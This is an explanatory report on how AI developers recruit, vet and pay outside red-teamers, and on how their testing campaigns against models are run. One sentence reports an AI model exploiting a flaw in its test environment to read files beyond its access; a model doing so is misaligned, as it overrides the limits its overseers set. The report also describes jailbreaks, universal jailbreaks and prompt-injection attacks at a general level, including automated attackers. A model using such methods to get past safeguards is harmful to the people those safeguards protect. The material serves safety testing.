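# Freelance and Crowdsourced Red-Teamers Hired by AI Developers

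## Who the outside testers are and how developers reach them

Red teaming means testing an AI system by acting as an adversary, to find harmful outputs or weak safeguards before others do. Safeguards are measures meant to stop the system from producing harm, such as refusals trained into the model, filters, or account monitoring. AI developers like OpenAI and Anthropic do part of this testing with their own staff. The rest is done by outside testers, who red-team a developer's system for pay or other reward without being its employees. They include biologists and lawyers who give a few hours a year, specialist firms, gig workers, and hobbyists seeking prize money.

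The term "red team" comes from the military. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues recount in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) that the U.S. armed forces assigned some of their own people to play the enemy in war games, and the team was red because the presumed enemy in the Cold War was the Soviet Union. Computer security borrowed the term for teams that break into an organisation's systems, with its permission, to show what a real intruder could do. People who test chatbots and image generators now mostly try to get the model to produce something it should refuse, and they record how it happened so that the developer can repair the safeguard. An input that succeeds is called a jailbreak.

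Employees can also red-team a model, and they may have to when the model is too secret or the legal position too awkward to involve outsiders. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for bringing in outside testers. They find risks nobody had listed, they find ways past existing defences, they know things the company doesn't, such as regional politics or medicine, and their independence makes the results easier to trust. The last reason is weaker than the others because the developer still picks and pays the testers.

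### Work that resembles red teaming

Much of the paid human work behind a chatbot is rating and labelling, in which workers read the model's answers and mark which is better or which breaks a rule. Red-teamers instead try to make the model fail. Many red-teaming jobs also involve some rating, because somebody has to judge whether the output was actually harmful, and often the tester does it. Gillespie and colleagues distinguish red-teaming by its adversarial intent, so they leave out users who press ChatGPT's thumbs-down button, since those users report failures but weren't necessarily trying to cause them.

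*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) distinguishes red teaming, which stress-tests specific safeguards, from expert probing, which assesses what a model could help someone do without safeguards. For the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of specialists a "helpful-only" model, trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. The specialists tried their own biological scenarios from start to finish and scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

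That distinction is newer than the practice. In 2024 Ahmad and colleagues still counted it as red teaming when scientists judged how well OpenAI's o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. The same year, OpenAI asked the red teamers testing its voice model GPT-4o to explore what the model could do as well as to attack its mitigations. Older figures for "red teamers" therefore probably include people who would now be classed as expert probers.

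An AI red-teamer mostly tests a model's behaviour, using inputs much like any user's, while people who attack computer networks, an older trade, target an organisation's machines and data. The two are easy to confuse now that models can hack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, covers both a hacking test and a red-teaming exercise. Irregular, a security lab, measured the model's hacking capability by setting it 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, of which it solved 86. This was not red-teaming, because the model did the attacking. In the separate red-teaming exercise, four private organisations attacked the model to see whether its safeguards would give way.

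### The people

Invited experts are testers whom a developer chooses for their professional knowledge and usually hires directly. For its Red Teaming Network, for example, OpenAI openly invited people in fields including chemistry, law, anthropology, child safety and linguistics to apply, and did not require experience with AI. A member might work as few as five to ten hours a year.

A gig tester is a self-employed contractor who works by the hour or by the task, through a platform or a vendor. A vendor is a company that recruits and manages testers and sells their work to AI developers. Crowdworkers are gig testers whom a developer or vendor recruits in large numbers for short tasks, usually without asking for expertise. They give the developer a large number of attempts and presumably more variety, since several hundred people will try things that a dozen specialists wouldn't think of.

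Bounty hunters earn money only when they find something. In April 2026 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's biological safeguards, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026). A universal jailbreak works on many different forbidden requests without being redesigned for each, which makes it far more useful to a criminal than a prompt that works on only one. Partial successes could earn smaller awards. Only applicants with experience in red teaming, security or biosecurity were eligible, and the contest covered only the Codex desktop app.

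Some outside testers are employees of firms whose business is attacking AI systems. Gillespie and colleagues name Noma, Hidden Layer, Protect AI and Mindgard among the small companies selling AI safety and data services, and think these companies' customers may be developers who can't afford their own red team.

Volunteers are a borderline case. In 2023, more than 2,000 of them attacked leading language models at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. They included security consultants and doctoral students, and the organisers lowered the technical barriers enough for children to join. The line between volunteering and paid work is blurred, as Gillespie and colleagues point out that invited experts have also worked for credits, job prospects or bragging rights where one might have expected them to be paid.

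### The chain from developer to worker

Developers deal directly with the experts they invite. The developer knows the expert's name and field, and the expert knows whose model they are testing.

A developer can reach gig testers through two intermediaries. It contracts with a vendor, which finds workers through a platform, the website where people sign up, receive tasks and collect their pay. Some vendors run their own platform. The platform has at least an account with payment details for each worker. Each party needs to know only those it deals with directly, so the developer can receive a file of attacks without learning who wrote them, and a worker can spend weeks attacking a model without being told whose it is.

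In 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside organisations that assess its models before release, and these make the terms of the agreement confidential. A vendor bound by a similar clause couldn't show its workers the agreement they were working under. Gillespie and colleagues write that when a company splits up work and passes it to people scattered across the globe, the labour becomes harder to trace and its legal protections harder to assert. They see red teaming moving in this direction, towards outside data-work vendors that are often overseas.

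Platforms and vendors pass findings up to the developer because the developer is paying for them, but they have no such reason to tell workers what became of a finding. A worker who wants to know whether anyone fixed the problem has to ask the platform, which has to ask the vendor.

Testers at specialist firms work more closely with developers. OpenAI says it has longstanding relationships with the four organisations that tested GPT-6 Astra. Over several launches, their testers have learned the company's policies and how it evaluates findings, and have refined their attacks accordingly. A crowdworker on a short task has no chance to learn this. Contest operators also act as intermediaries. Gray Swan, which builds automated attack tools, also runs an "arena" that supplies attacks for testing. A developer can buy a test built from those attacks without dealing with the participants.

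### One assignment

A campaign is a single red-teaming effort directed at a particular model, product or kind of harm. For example, an employment lawyer might agree to test a chatbot for bias in hiring. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI runs its campaigns.

Before a company contacts an outside tester, such as a lawyer, its staff have already decided roughly what worries them. They try to specify what each risk is, who it would affect, and who would pose it. They have also chosen which version of the model to provide, and each option has drawbacks. Testing an early version without safeguards shows what the underlying model can do, but that version is harder to use and its faults may be gone by launch. Testing the finished product shows exactly how it behaves for users, but they already have it by then.

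The lawyer next receives a briefing. It describes the model, its known limits and its existing safeguards, as far as the company is willing to share them. It also explains how to use the testing interface, which risks take priority, and how to write up a result. Some briefings let the tester choose what to explore. Others specify the topic, the imagined adversary and the format of the answers. The interface may be the ordinary product, an API for sending requests in bulk, or a custom page that shows several of the model's answers side by side.

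The lawyer then tests the model by posing as an employer, asking for help sorting applicants, and watching for advice based on race or religion. The lawyer records each finding in writing, with the exact prompts and replies, the category of harm, and a risk rating, which can be as simple as low, medium or high. The lawyer also explains the rating, because an engineer might not otherwise see why a bland-looking answer would get an employer sued.

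The lawyer's work may end there, and OpenAI's staff then review the records. They check whether an existing policy covers each example and, if so, whether the model broke it. Where no policy applies, they either write one or change how they want the model to behave. They also turn good prompts into automated tests, which they can easily rerun on later versions. After outside testers found gaps in DALL-E 3, an image generator, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many similar prompts based on theirs.

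The timetable can be tight. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio received access to OpenAI's model on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. One serious finding was that an early variant, with the separate filtering systems switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused them all. SecureBio received updated configurations on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio also measured capabilities in those weeks, so even a recent engagement can mix red teaming with probing.

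### How the practice began

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) dates the company's use of outside experts to early 2022, when they tested the image generator DALL-E 2. The testers found a class of prompts that got past the block on sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened the block before deployment.

In the same year, Anthropic recruited several hundred untrained crowdworkers, told them to make a chatbot behave badly, and had them judge how harmful its replies were. Developers were therefore recruiting both experts and large groups of untrained testers before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

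OpenAI recruited more than 50 experts to test GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Gillespie and colleagues note that they came mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the work of policing content on online platforms. The open call of September 2023, which closed on 1 December, sought a wider range of people. Until then, OpenAI had recruited testers separately before each major launch, but now it wanted a permanent group it could call on at any stage of development.

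### Who uses outside testers in late 2026

Anthropic used at least two kinds of outside tester for Claude Fable 5, which it launched in June 2026. Participants in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours testing the model, and red-teaming organisations tested it afterwards. Neither group found a universal jailbreak, according to the company statement quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*. In its system card of the same month, Anthropic reports internal and external red teaming of the safeguards against hacking. The system card for a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, has separate headings for external red teaming and a live bug bounty, both under attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads. In September, Anthropic disclosed that an outside partner had seen its model Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in the test environment to read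 files it shouldn't have reached.

OpenAI's list for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is longer. SecureBio tested the biological safeguards. Gray Swan ran 1,810 hidden-instruction attacks from its arena and estimated that an attacker given 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The four private organisations looked for jailbreaks using both human skill and automated tools. They had better access than any customer because the testing connection showed them the stage at which a safeguard had blocked an attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

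OpenAI does not name the four organisations or disclose how many people they used or how many hours those people worked. It gave more figures for earlier models, reporting "more than 50" testers for GPT-4 and 65 red teamers in the final phase alone for GPT-4o. In 2026 its precise figures are for automated testing, measured in GPU-hours (one hour of work by one specialised chip). One portion of the automated attacks on Astra took about 200,000 GPU-hours. The overview of the GPT-5.6 card puts the automated search for universal jailbreaks at over 700,000 GPU-hours but describes the people involved only as "expert humans and external testers".

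Ahmad and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a developer might disclose which versions people tested and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds, and some examples that influenced decisions. OpenAI's account of the four organisations describes the kind of access, the criteria and the result, but not the testers, which makes the clean result hard to weigh. Finding nothing is stronger evidence when forty testers have looked for three months than when four have looked for a week, and the published account is consistent with either.

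Gig testers are the hardest to link to a particular developer. Gillespie and colleagues describe a general move towards vendors but don't match current vendors to developers. Readers of the GPT-5.6 overview can't tell which kind of tester OpenAI meant by "external testers", a phrase that would cover both a virologist under contract to OpenAI and a contractor who works by the task through two intermediaries.

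## Choosing, recruiting and vetting testers

Before choosing between a virologist under contract and a gig worker on a platform, who will find different things, a developer has to decide whether its question needs an outside person at all. A company that already has a reliable automated test for how often a model agrees to write phishing emails can run it on each new version without hiring anyone. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the choice between manual testing and a benchmark depends on how far the benchmark can be trusted. They found outside people most useful when a system could do something new and nobody had enough experience with it to know what a good benchmark would measure. For example, red-teamers trying GPT-4o's speech feature found that it sometimes imitated the user's own voice without being asked, which probably nobody had a test ready to detect.

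### What people and automated attackers each do well

A developer's own staff can start testing as soon as a model runs. They know how the company trained it and have seen the early results, so OpenAI, for example, may have them test it first and tell outsiders where to look. But they share the designers' assumptions about what will go wrong, and they probably don't include a paediatric nurse or anyone who has run an election in Kenya.

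An automated attacker is a program, usually a language model, that writes attacks, reads the replies and tries again. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compares automated and manual attacks on Crucible, a free site where the firm Dreadnode sets puzzles in attacking AI systems. It covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for users who did everything by hand.

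That gap probably overstates what automation itself contributed. Only 5.2% of users automated anything, and people who can write an attack script are likely to be better attackers anyway. On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, manual attackers who succeeded were often about five times faster. Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human strategy with automated execution, but in their data purely automated efforts succeeded more often (76.9%) than mixed ones (63.1%), perhaps because people turned to a mixture on the harder challenges.

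On Crucible, a person still had to set up the automation. By July 2026, OpenAI had a model, GPT-Red, that could plan and refine attacks without a person. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes its training against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time, which used about as much computing power as OpenAI spends on the reinforcement-learning stage of a production model. The researchers then took scenarios from a 2025 challenge in which people had attacked AI agents by prompt injection (planting instructions in material that an agent reads). They replaced the human attacks with new ones that GPT-Red wrote against GPT-5.1, the original target. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than the people had. Even GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, no practice against the target and only a single attempt, roughly matched the people.

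It is unclear how much the GPT-Red comparison shows about skilled human testers, because it uses average success rates. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study that used both human and automated attackers, warns that beginners and people who spam the submission form may account for most of the human attacks in such comparisons, which lowers the average. A developer who chooses testers carefully isn't hiring the average contestant. Counting attempts is no fairer, because a program can make thousands in the time a person takes to make a few.

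OpenAI also replayed the human attacks from the 2025 challenge against its newer model GPT-5.6, and none of them worked. GPT-Red, which could adapt to the new model, still got through, though in fewer than 4% of attempts. The people had no chance to revise their attacks, so the replay shows that old human attacks lose their effectiveness, but not what the same people could do now. Wallace and colleagues add that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

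Automated red-teaming still needs people to set its goals. When GPT-Red attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, it achieved all three of its objectives, but staff had chosen the objectives, described the machine and supplied a simulation to practise on. Automated attackers can also lack variety. Early versions of GPT-Red that trained against only one defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, and OpenAI had to add more defenders to broaden the range.

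Judging whether an attack worked can be harder than producing it. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) relied on automated judges. The researchers acknowledged that human judges would have been preferable, but for some goals only a specialist could tell whether the output was really harmful. They also didn't train or test their small attack model specifically for languages other than English. A larger model may cope better, but a developer should check this before relying on one in a language such as Swahili.

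Human ideas can also improve an automated attacker. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes a system that chooses from a library of attacks and adds its own. The system succeeded 75% of the time with only human-devised attacks, 78% with only its own, and over 80% with both.

Researchers now publish far more about automated red-teaming than about manual red-teaming. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected 228 published exercises and methods, 190 automated and 38 manual. These counts cover only published work, so we can't infer from them who does the work inside companies. The same team ran 22,500 automated attacks, varying the instructions but not the attacker, and found that some properties of the instructions predicted how often the attacks succeeded. The people who write the instructions therefore still partly determine what an automated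 campaign finds.

OpenAI still used people after it built GPT-Red, including the four outside organisations that attacked GPT-6 Astra, so automation hasn't replaced testers altogether.

Automated systems probably now run most of the red-teaming tests at the largest developers, and they are better than most people at prompt injection. People are still needed to think of new kinds of harm and to decide whether a strange answer is dangerous.

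Invited experts are most useful for judging how risky a model's answers are, and this is getting harder. Ahmad and colleagues expected that it would require more knowledge as models improved. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* gives an example from ordinary training work. One expert could devise three or four linguistics tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 model couldn't do, but only one or two that GPT-5 couldn't. Failing a linguistics task is different from producing dangerous advice under attack, but a biologist who judges such advice presumably faces the same difficulty. Experts are also scarce and slow, and many have no experience of attacking systems, so a chemist may report that a safeguard held when a practised attacker would have got past it in an hour.

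Crowdworkers used to supply volume, which automation now supplies more cheaply, but they can still contribute a range of languages, ages and habits of speech. Even in a large group, though, most people may do little. On Crucible, whose users were not crowdworkers, the median user made 18 attempts, one user made 37,698 (more than a sixth of all attempts), and 41.1% of users never solved a challenge.

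### Fitting the cohort to the campaign

A cohort is the group of testers a developer assembles for one campaign. To choose one, OpenAI starts with what it doesn't know about the model and with a threat model, a structured guess about who might cause harm and how. Its staff draw on early test results, past trouble with content policies and the uses they expect. They then choose testers, considering profession, education, gender, age, location and language. The testers can later widen or narrow the list of topics to test, since they may know of risks that the staff missed.

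Ahmad and colleagues publish sample questions for each area of testing. They don't say which profession should answer each one, so the right-hand column below is an inference.

| Area | Sample question | Who could plausibly answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Natural sciences | Does the model make risky work faster, cheaper or possible with less expertise? | A working scientist who knows how long the work normally takes |
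| Medicine | Is the model overconfident, and does it invent citations? | A clinician who can spot a confident mistake |
| Elections | Could the model help write campaign material or target voters? | Someone who has worked on campaigns in the country concerned |
| Bias | Does the model treat people differently by race or religion in hiring or lending? | An employment or credit specialist, along with people from the groups at risk |

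The expertise testers need depends on the product, as OpenAI's cohorts for GPT-4 and DALL-E 3 show. For GPT-4, a language model, OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's capacity to act autonomously and seek power. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, it looked more for experience with misleading images and with bias in how pictures represent people. A text model might explain a dangerous procedure to a novice, while an image generator is more likely to fake a photograph of a politician, so most of what the GPT-4 chemists knew would have been of little use in testing DALL-E 3.

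Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 also turned up self-harm imagery and ways to obtain sexually explicit pictures, both outside the two priorities above. It seems wise to leave some of a cohort's time unassigned to look for problems that set priorities may miss.

Testers' languages and regions affect the data they produce as well as what they find. The people who tested GPT-4o had a wider range of voices and accents than a cohort from one city could have provided, and OpenAI used their recordings to build tests of how well the model served different speakers.

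### Joining an expert network

OpenAI's Red Teaming Network is an example of the expert route. After its 2023 open call, OpenAI selected members on a rolling basis. It looked for demonstrated expertise in a relevant field, a passion for improving AI safety, and no conflicts of interest. It also wanted people from varied regions and under-represented groups, and people fluent in more than one language. Technical ability was optional. The passion criterion may favour people who already share the company's view of which risks matter.

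After joining, members wait for OpenAI to contact them about a project that fits their expertise, which may concern an unreleased model or one already on sale. OpenAI tells them not to expect to test every new model. It also says it will emphasise new perspectives in later campaigns, so taking part once may make another invitation less likely. Each member agrees to an individual time commitment, which may be only a few hours a year. OpenAI pays members for the projects they join, under a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). Between campaigns, they can discuss general red-teaming practice with each other.

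The pay isn't enough to live on and isn't meant to be. The work suits people who already have a salary, such as hospital doctors or lecturers. OpenAI's page still listed applications as closed in November 2026, although an early version had said they might re-open for future rounds.

### Getting work through a platform

The platform route is open to many more people. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes companies such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier as middlemen that supply professionals to AI developers. They mostly sell general AI training work, in which people write or grade examples for a model to learn from, but some platforms also advertise for red-teamers.

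In one advert, Alignerr, a platform that recruits freelance red-teamers, offers 10 to 40 hours a week of remote contract work at $15 to $75 an hour. Applicants submit a résumé, complete a short screening, and go on to project matching and onboarding. According to the advert, the whole application takes 10 to 15 minutes, which is enough time to reject someone who can't write clearly but hardly enough to find out whether they can attack a model. Applicants need a strong understanding of cybersecurity, threat modelling or penetration testing (breaking into systems with permission), but a background in security or AI safety research is only a plus.

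Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine also published as *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers*, follows people further along this route. Dzieza spoke to more than 30 workers, many of them at Mercor. The feature covers general AI training work, so it is direct evidence of how these companies recruit and manage people but only indirect evidence about red teaming. The closest task is writing "stumpers", requests that a model will fail, which resembles red teaming in method but is meant to make the model more capable.

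One worker, whom Dzieza calls Katya, found her job through a LinkedIn post from a company called Crossing Hurdles. The post linked to Mercor, where an automated interviewer named Melvin questioned her on camera about her résumé. A few weeks later Mercor offered her a job, which required her to sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. She then joined a Slack channel where hundreds of people were already working for an unnamed client.

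Some projects also require assessments. When Mercor closed one project and invited its workers to a nearly identical one, the workers asked whether they had to retake the assessments they had already passed. Getting through an interview doesn't guarantee work. Katya applied for dozens of jobs and got three. Platforms have little reason to limit how many people they interview or accept, because automated interviews cost them very little and they owe idle contractors nothing.

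The monitoring software, Insightful, tracked working time to the second. It could mark time as unproductive, which Mercor could then deduct from pay, and it prompted workers who had stopped typing for a few minutes. Companies told Dzieza they need such software to record hours accurately and to stop workers from using AI. Some workers switched it off and worked unpaid to appear faster.

This kind of monitoring would be a poor fit for red teaming. Mulla and colleagues could recognise manual attackers on Crucible partly by their long pauses to study a reply before writing the next prompt. Software that counts these pauses as idle time would push testers towards quick, obvious attempts.

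Pressure on testers can also undermine the work they produce. When Mercor cut one retail expert's target time for writing a stumper, a prompt that chatbots can't answer, from eight hours to three and a half, she turned off the monitoring and asked chatbots how to change her prompt so that they would fail. She then asked another chatbot whether the prompt sounded AI-generated and, if so, to make it sound more human. A developer who pays for attacks written by people could likewise receive some that AI partly wrote. Automated tools are legitimate in much red teaming, so the contract should say whether testers may use them and require testers to record when they do.

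Projects can stop without notice. Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. Her next offer arrived at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an onboarding call 45 minutes after she signed. Mercor said another project, which had about 5,000 workers and was for Meta, would last until the end of the year, but ended it in early November. Workers on Surge's platform may learn they have lost the job only when they log in and find no tasks.

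Dzieza traces much of this to how developers buy data. A developer orders a batch, pauses while it checks the effect on its model, and may then want something different, such as data from organic chemists only. Vendors themselves often get little warning. Mercor's spokesperson replied that project work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. Red-teaming campaigns are also short and depend on release dates, so gig testers probably face the same interruptions. A developer can reduce them by booking a fixed group for a fixed period, which also gives testers time to learn the system.

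### Extra checks for biology and hacking

Biological and cyber testing need more careful vetting because the skill that qualifies testers also makes the findings useful to them. A trained virologist might be able to act on a model's dangerous answer that a novice may not be able to use. Ahmad and colleagues warn that red teaming can produce information, including new jailbreaks, that helps criminals. They call for control of information, strict access protocols and responsible disclosure, which means reporting a flaw so that the developer can fix it before others learn of it.

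The Network's published criteria don't describe how OpenAI checks applicants, and they are the same for a biologist as for an economist. OpenAI's 2026 bounty for biological jailbreaks was stricter because it required relevant experience. Experience is evidence of competence, but it is weak evidence that someone can be trusted.

An ordinary platform background check may not settle that either. Dzieza doesn't say what Mercor's covers, and a check for criminal convictions wouldn't reveal an invented laboratory job. For the most sensitive work, a developer could confirm identity and employment directly, ask for references from people in the field, and limit each tester to the material their task requires. These checks matter most when testers receive a model without its usual safeguards, because it may give them help that the public can't get. Vetting should also cover the tester's welfare, including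 whether violent or sexual material is likely to do them particular harm.

### Conflicts of interest and early access

OpenAI asks for members of its red-teaming network to have no conflicts of interest, but its call for applications doesn't say what counts as a conflict. A strict definition would exclude many of the people OpenAI wants. The best person to test a medical chatbot may also be advising a hospital that is about to buy one, and a leading researcher on jailbreaks may have a paper that depends on finding more of them.

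Ahmad and colleagues call a related problem "picking early winners". Testers often have research or business interests of their own, and they see a new model before their rivals do. A researcher could plan experiments around an ability that isn't yet public, and an entrepreneur could start building a product. An NDA can stop them from publishing what they saw, but they still have the knowledge. Ahmad and colleagues say the problem needs addressing but don't offer a remedy.

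Rotating testers spreads the advantage among more people, and OpenAI's preference for new perspectives partly does this. Rotation loses the experience that regular testers build up, but regulars may come to depend on the company's invitations, which gives them a reason to soften an unwelcome finding. A developer could keep a few regulars, replace the rest each time, and publish the interests that testers declared.

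Conflicts of interest are harder to manage on gig platforms. Some Mercor contractors keep their regular jobs, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, and Mercor's chief executive acknowledged that their submissions could expose trade secrets. A bank's security analyst who tests a financial chatbot in the evenings could easily draw on confidential information. The usual remedy is to declare the conflict, but gig workers often don't know who the client is, so they can't tell whether they have one. The vendor would have to check for conflicts itself, since it knows both parties.

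### Signs of a badly chosen cohort

An outsider can start by asking what each tester was recruited to find out. If the developer can only give a headcount, it may have taken whoever was available. The testers' backgrounds should also match the developer's stated priorities. OpenAI named the natural sciences among its priorities for GPT-4, yet Gillespie and colleagues report that its testers came mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety. That doesn't prove the scientific testing was poor, but it is a reason to ask how many scientists took part. There is similar reason for doubt if a product is sold in Brazil and Indonesia but its testers all wrote in English.

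Someone running the campaign can check the results for signs of poor recruitment or planning. If two people produced nearly all the findings, the others may have lacked the skill, the time or a clear task. If testers rate an answer as high risk but can't explain why, they probably lack the expertise the question needed. The organizer can also compare the testers' findings with those of an automated attacker. If the two lists are almost identical, the testers mostly duplicated the program's work.

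A cohort that finds nothing is the hardest to judge, because the cause may be good safeguards or weak testers. The developer can check by having the same testers spend a day on an older version with known faults, without telling them what the faults are. If they miss most of the faults, the developer should change the cohort before drawing any conclusion about the new model.

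## Setting and judging pay

How much a developer pays, and for what, affects who applies to test its models and how they spend their time. Developers rarely publish their rates, so the best public evidence on gig testers' pay comes from platforms' job adverts. For invited experts, there is little public evidence beyond one newspaper report from 2023.

### Advertised rates in late 2026

AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects hourly rates from the public job boards of AI training platforms. For red-teaming and safety roles open to US residents, the median advertised rate was $90 an hour between 7 November and 4 December 2026. The medians at four platforms were $50 at Mercor, $63 at Alignerr, $95 at Handshake and $150 at AfterQuery. That threefold gap is fairly narrow for this industry. For experts in law, medicine and finance, the highest-paying platform advertised 12.5 times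 the rate of the lowest-paying one.

These are advertised rates, and actual earnings may be lower. A platform can advertise $90 an hour for a project that provides only six hours of work. Some adverts give a range too wide to be very useful, such as Alignerr's $15 to $75.

AITraining.jobs also has a reason to make the work look attractive, because it may earn a commission when people sign up through its referral links. Its *AI Training Coding Jobs* discloses this and says the commission never changes what a platform pays. The rates it lists come from public adverts, though, so anyone can check them.

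Red teaming seems to pay better than AI training work in general. The median for red-teaming roles open to US residents was $90 an hour. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* gives a median of $50 for all kinds of work, based on 3,262 advertised rates on 49 platforms. Part of the difference is probably geography, because the $50 figure covers every country. Maths and science roles open to US residents also had a median of $90, so testers don't seem to earn a premium over other skilled workers for dealing with unpleasant material.

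### Language and country

OpenTrain's adverts show how much the rate depends on language. In July 2026 the platform was recruiting for the following part-time roles. The general safety role comes from *AI Safety Red Teamer* (2026), and the English-language role open worldwide comes from *LLM Red-Teamer for Adversarial Testing and Evaluation* (2026).

| Role | Where applicants could live | Advertised hourly rate |
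|---|---|---|
| Quality lead for red-teaming projects | United States | up to $100 |
| General safety red-teamer | United States and 32 European countries | $70–$84 |
| English-language red-teamer | Worldwide | $40–$65 |
| Norwegian and English | Worldwide | $48–$62 |
| Portuguese and English | 30 countries, including Austria and Belgium | $29–$45 |
| Bengali and English | Worldwide | $20–$22 |
| Odia (a language of eastern India) and English | Worldwide | $20–$22 |

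The Norwegian and Bengali roles make the fairest comparison. OpenTrain wanted expert-level testers for at least 20 hours a week in both roles and accepted applicants from anywhere, but offered Norwegian speakers more than twice as much. The most likely reason is that most Bengali speakers live in Bangladesh and India, where wages are lower and a platform can fill the role for $20. A Bengali speaker living in London would be offered the same rate. Where testers live also matters, since the general safety role, which excludes applicants from Asia, Africa and Latin America, pays more than the English role open to applicants worldwide.

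Qualifications may explain part of the pay gap between the general and Bengali roles. For the general role, OpenTrain asked for a degree and at least five years of professional experience, although it labelled the job "entry" level. Technical skill doesn't reliably raise the rate. OpenTrain advertised $50 to $90 for specialists in prompt injection, but in October 2025 it had offered $40 for a role that required experience in penetration testing and several programming languages.

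The lower rates are hard to justify by the value of what the testers find. *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023) reports that Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher who tested GPT-4 in English and Farsi, found a higher proportion of invented names, numbers and events in Farsi. An hour of testing may well turn up more problems in a language where the model is weaker. A developer who buys multilingual testing from a vendor should ask what the testers in each language are paid, because a single price for the whole contract can hide large differences.

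### What invited experts earn

Murgia, writing in the Financial Times, spoke to more than a dozen of the experts who tested GPT-4. Most of them received about $100 an hour, and the experts each worked 10 to 40 hours over several months, which comes to $1,000 to $4,000 at that rate. Prices have risen since they did the work in 2022, so a developer who offers $100 an hour today is offering less in real terms than OpenAI did.

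OpenAI has not published a rate for its Red Teaming Network. In November 2025, it wrote that it offers compensation to all outside organisations that assess its models, as direct payment, help with the cost of using its models, or both, but it gave no amounts. It said some organisations decline the compensation because of their own policies. The chief executive of Haize Labs, a red-teaming firm that tested GPT-4o, told Sherwood News that OpenAI had paid the firm. The sum isn't public, and OpenAI did not respond to the outlet's request for comment.

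A virologist invited in late 2026 therefore has little to compare the pay with. The 2022 rate is one guide, but the virologist's own consulting fee is probably a better one. The $90 median for gig roles is less useful because it includes jobs that need no scientific training.

### Paying by the hour or by the task

Hourly pay suits open-ended testing because testers earn the same for an afternoon whether they spend it on a difficult safeguard or an easy one, so they have no financial reason to give up on the difficult one. It also makes the result more informative when testers find no problems, since they had a reason to keep looking and the developer knows how long they looked. However, slow or careless testers earn as much as good ones, which is why platforms use monitoring software like Mercor's.

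Some platforms set a price per task instead. One Alignerr advert, reproduced in *AI Red Team Analyst* on the job board aitrainer.work, offered $45 a task for work that included writing jailbreak attempts. At that price, a tester who finishes a task in half an hour earns $90 an hour, while one who needs two hours earns $22.50. This rewards testers for submitting the first acceptable attack and discourages them from trying something unfamiliar. It also leaves them underpaid if the developer underestimates how long a task takes. The developer can reduce this risk by timing a few people on a trial batch, including the hardest tasks, before setting the price.

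Mixing the two can be worse than using either alone. On some projects at Outlier, workers earn the full hourly rate up to a time limit, then a lower rate, and eventually nothing for an unfinished task. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* includes one worker's account of spending two hours on a document and fixing one of the two problems the system had flagged, but being unable to identify the second and facing zero pay when the time ran out. Outlier's projects are mostly ordinary training work, but in red teaming, the same pay scheme would lead people to avoid the attacks that take longest, which are often the ones a determined adversary would use.

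### Paying for findings

Developers can also pay only for findings they accept. Anthropic does this for security flaws reported through HackerOne, a site that runs such programmes for many companies. It pays nothing for a report that lacks the detail needed to reproduce the flaw, and when several people report the same flaw, it doesn't reward them all.

These rules suit ordinary software better than chatbots. A software bug usually recurs under the same conditions, but a model may give a dangerous answer to the same prompt only once in 50 tries. A developer could allow for this by accepting a measured failure rate as proof. Duplicate reports are also informative, because a jailbreak that 12 people find independently is easier to find than one that a single person finds. If only one of the 12 is paid, the others may not bother to report the next jailbreak they find. Testers also earn nothing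 for reporting that a safeguard held.

A bounty works the same way but offers a large reward for a specified result. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, describes one that tested experimental filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of ten forbidden questions the jailbreak got the model to answer. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and paid out $95,000. That included almost $3,000 in $50 payments for answering surveys about hours worked.

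The researchers estimated that participants had spent 4,720 hours, which makes the average about $20 an hour, with a 90% confidence interval of $13 to $29. An average is also a poor guide to what any one participant will earn when payment depends on success.

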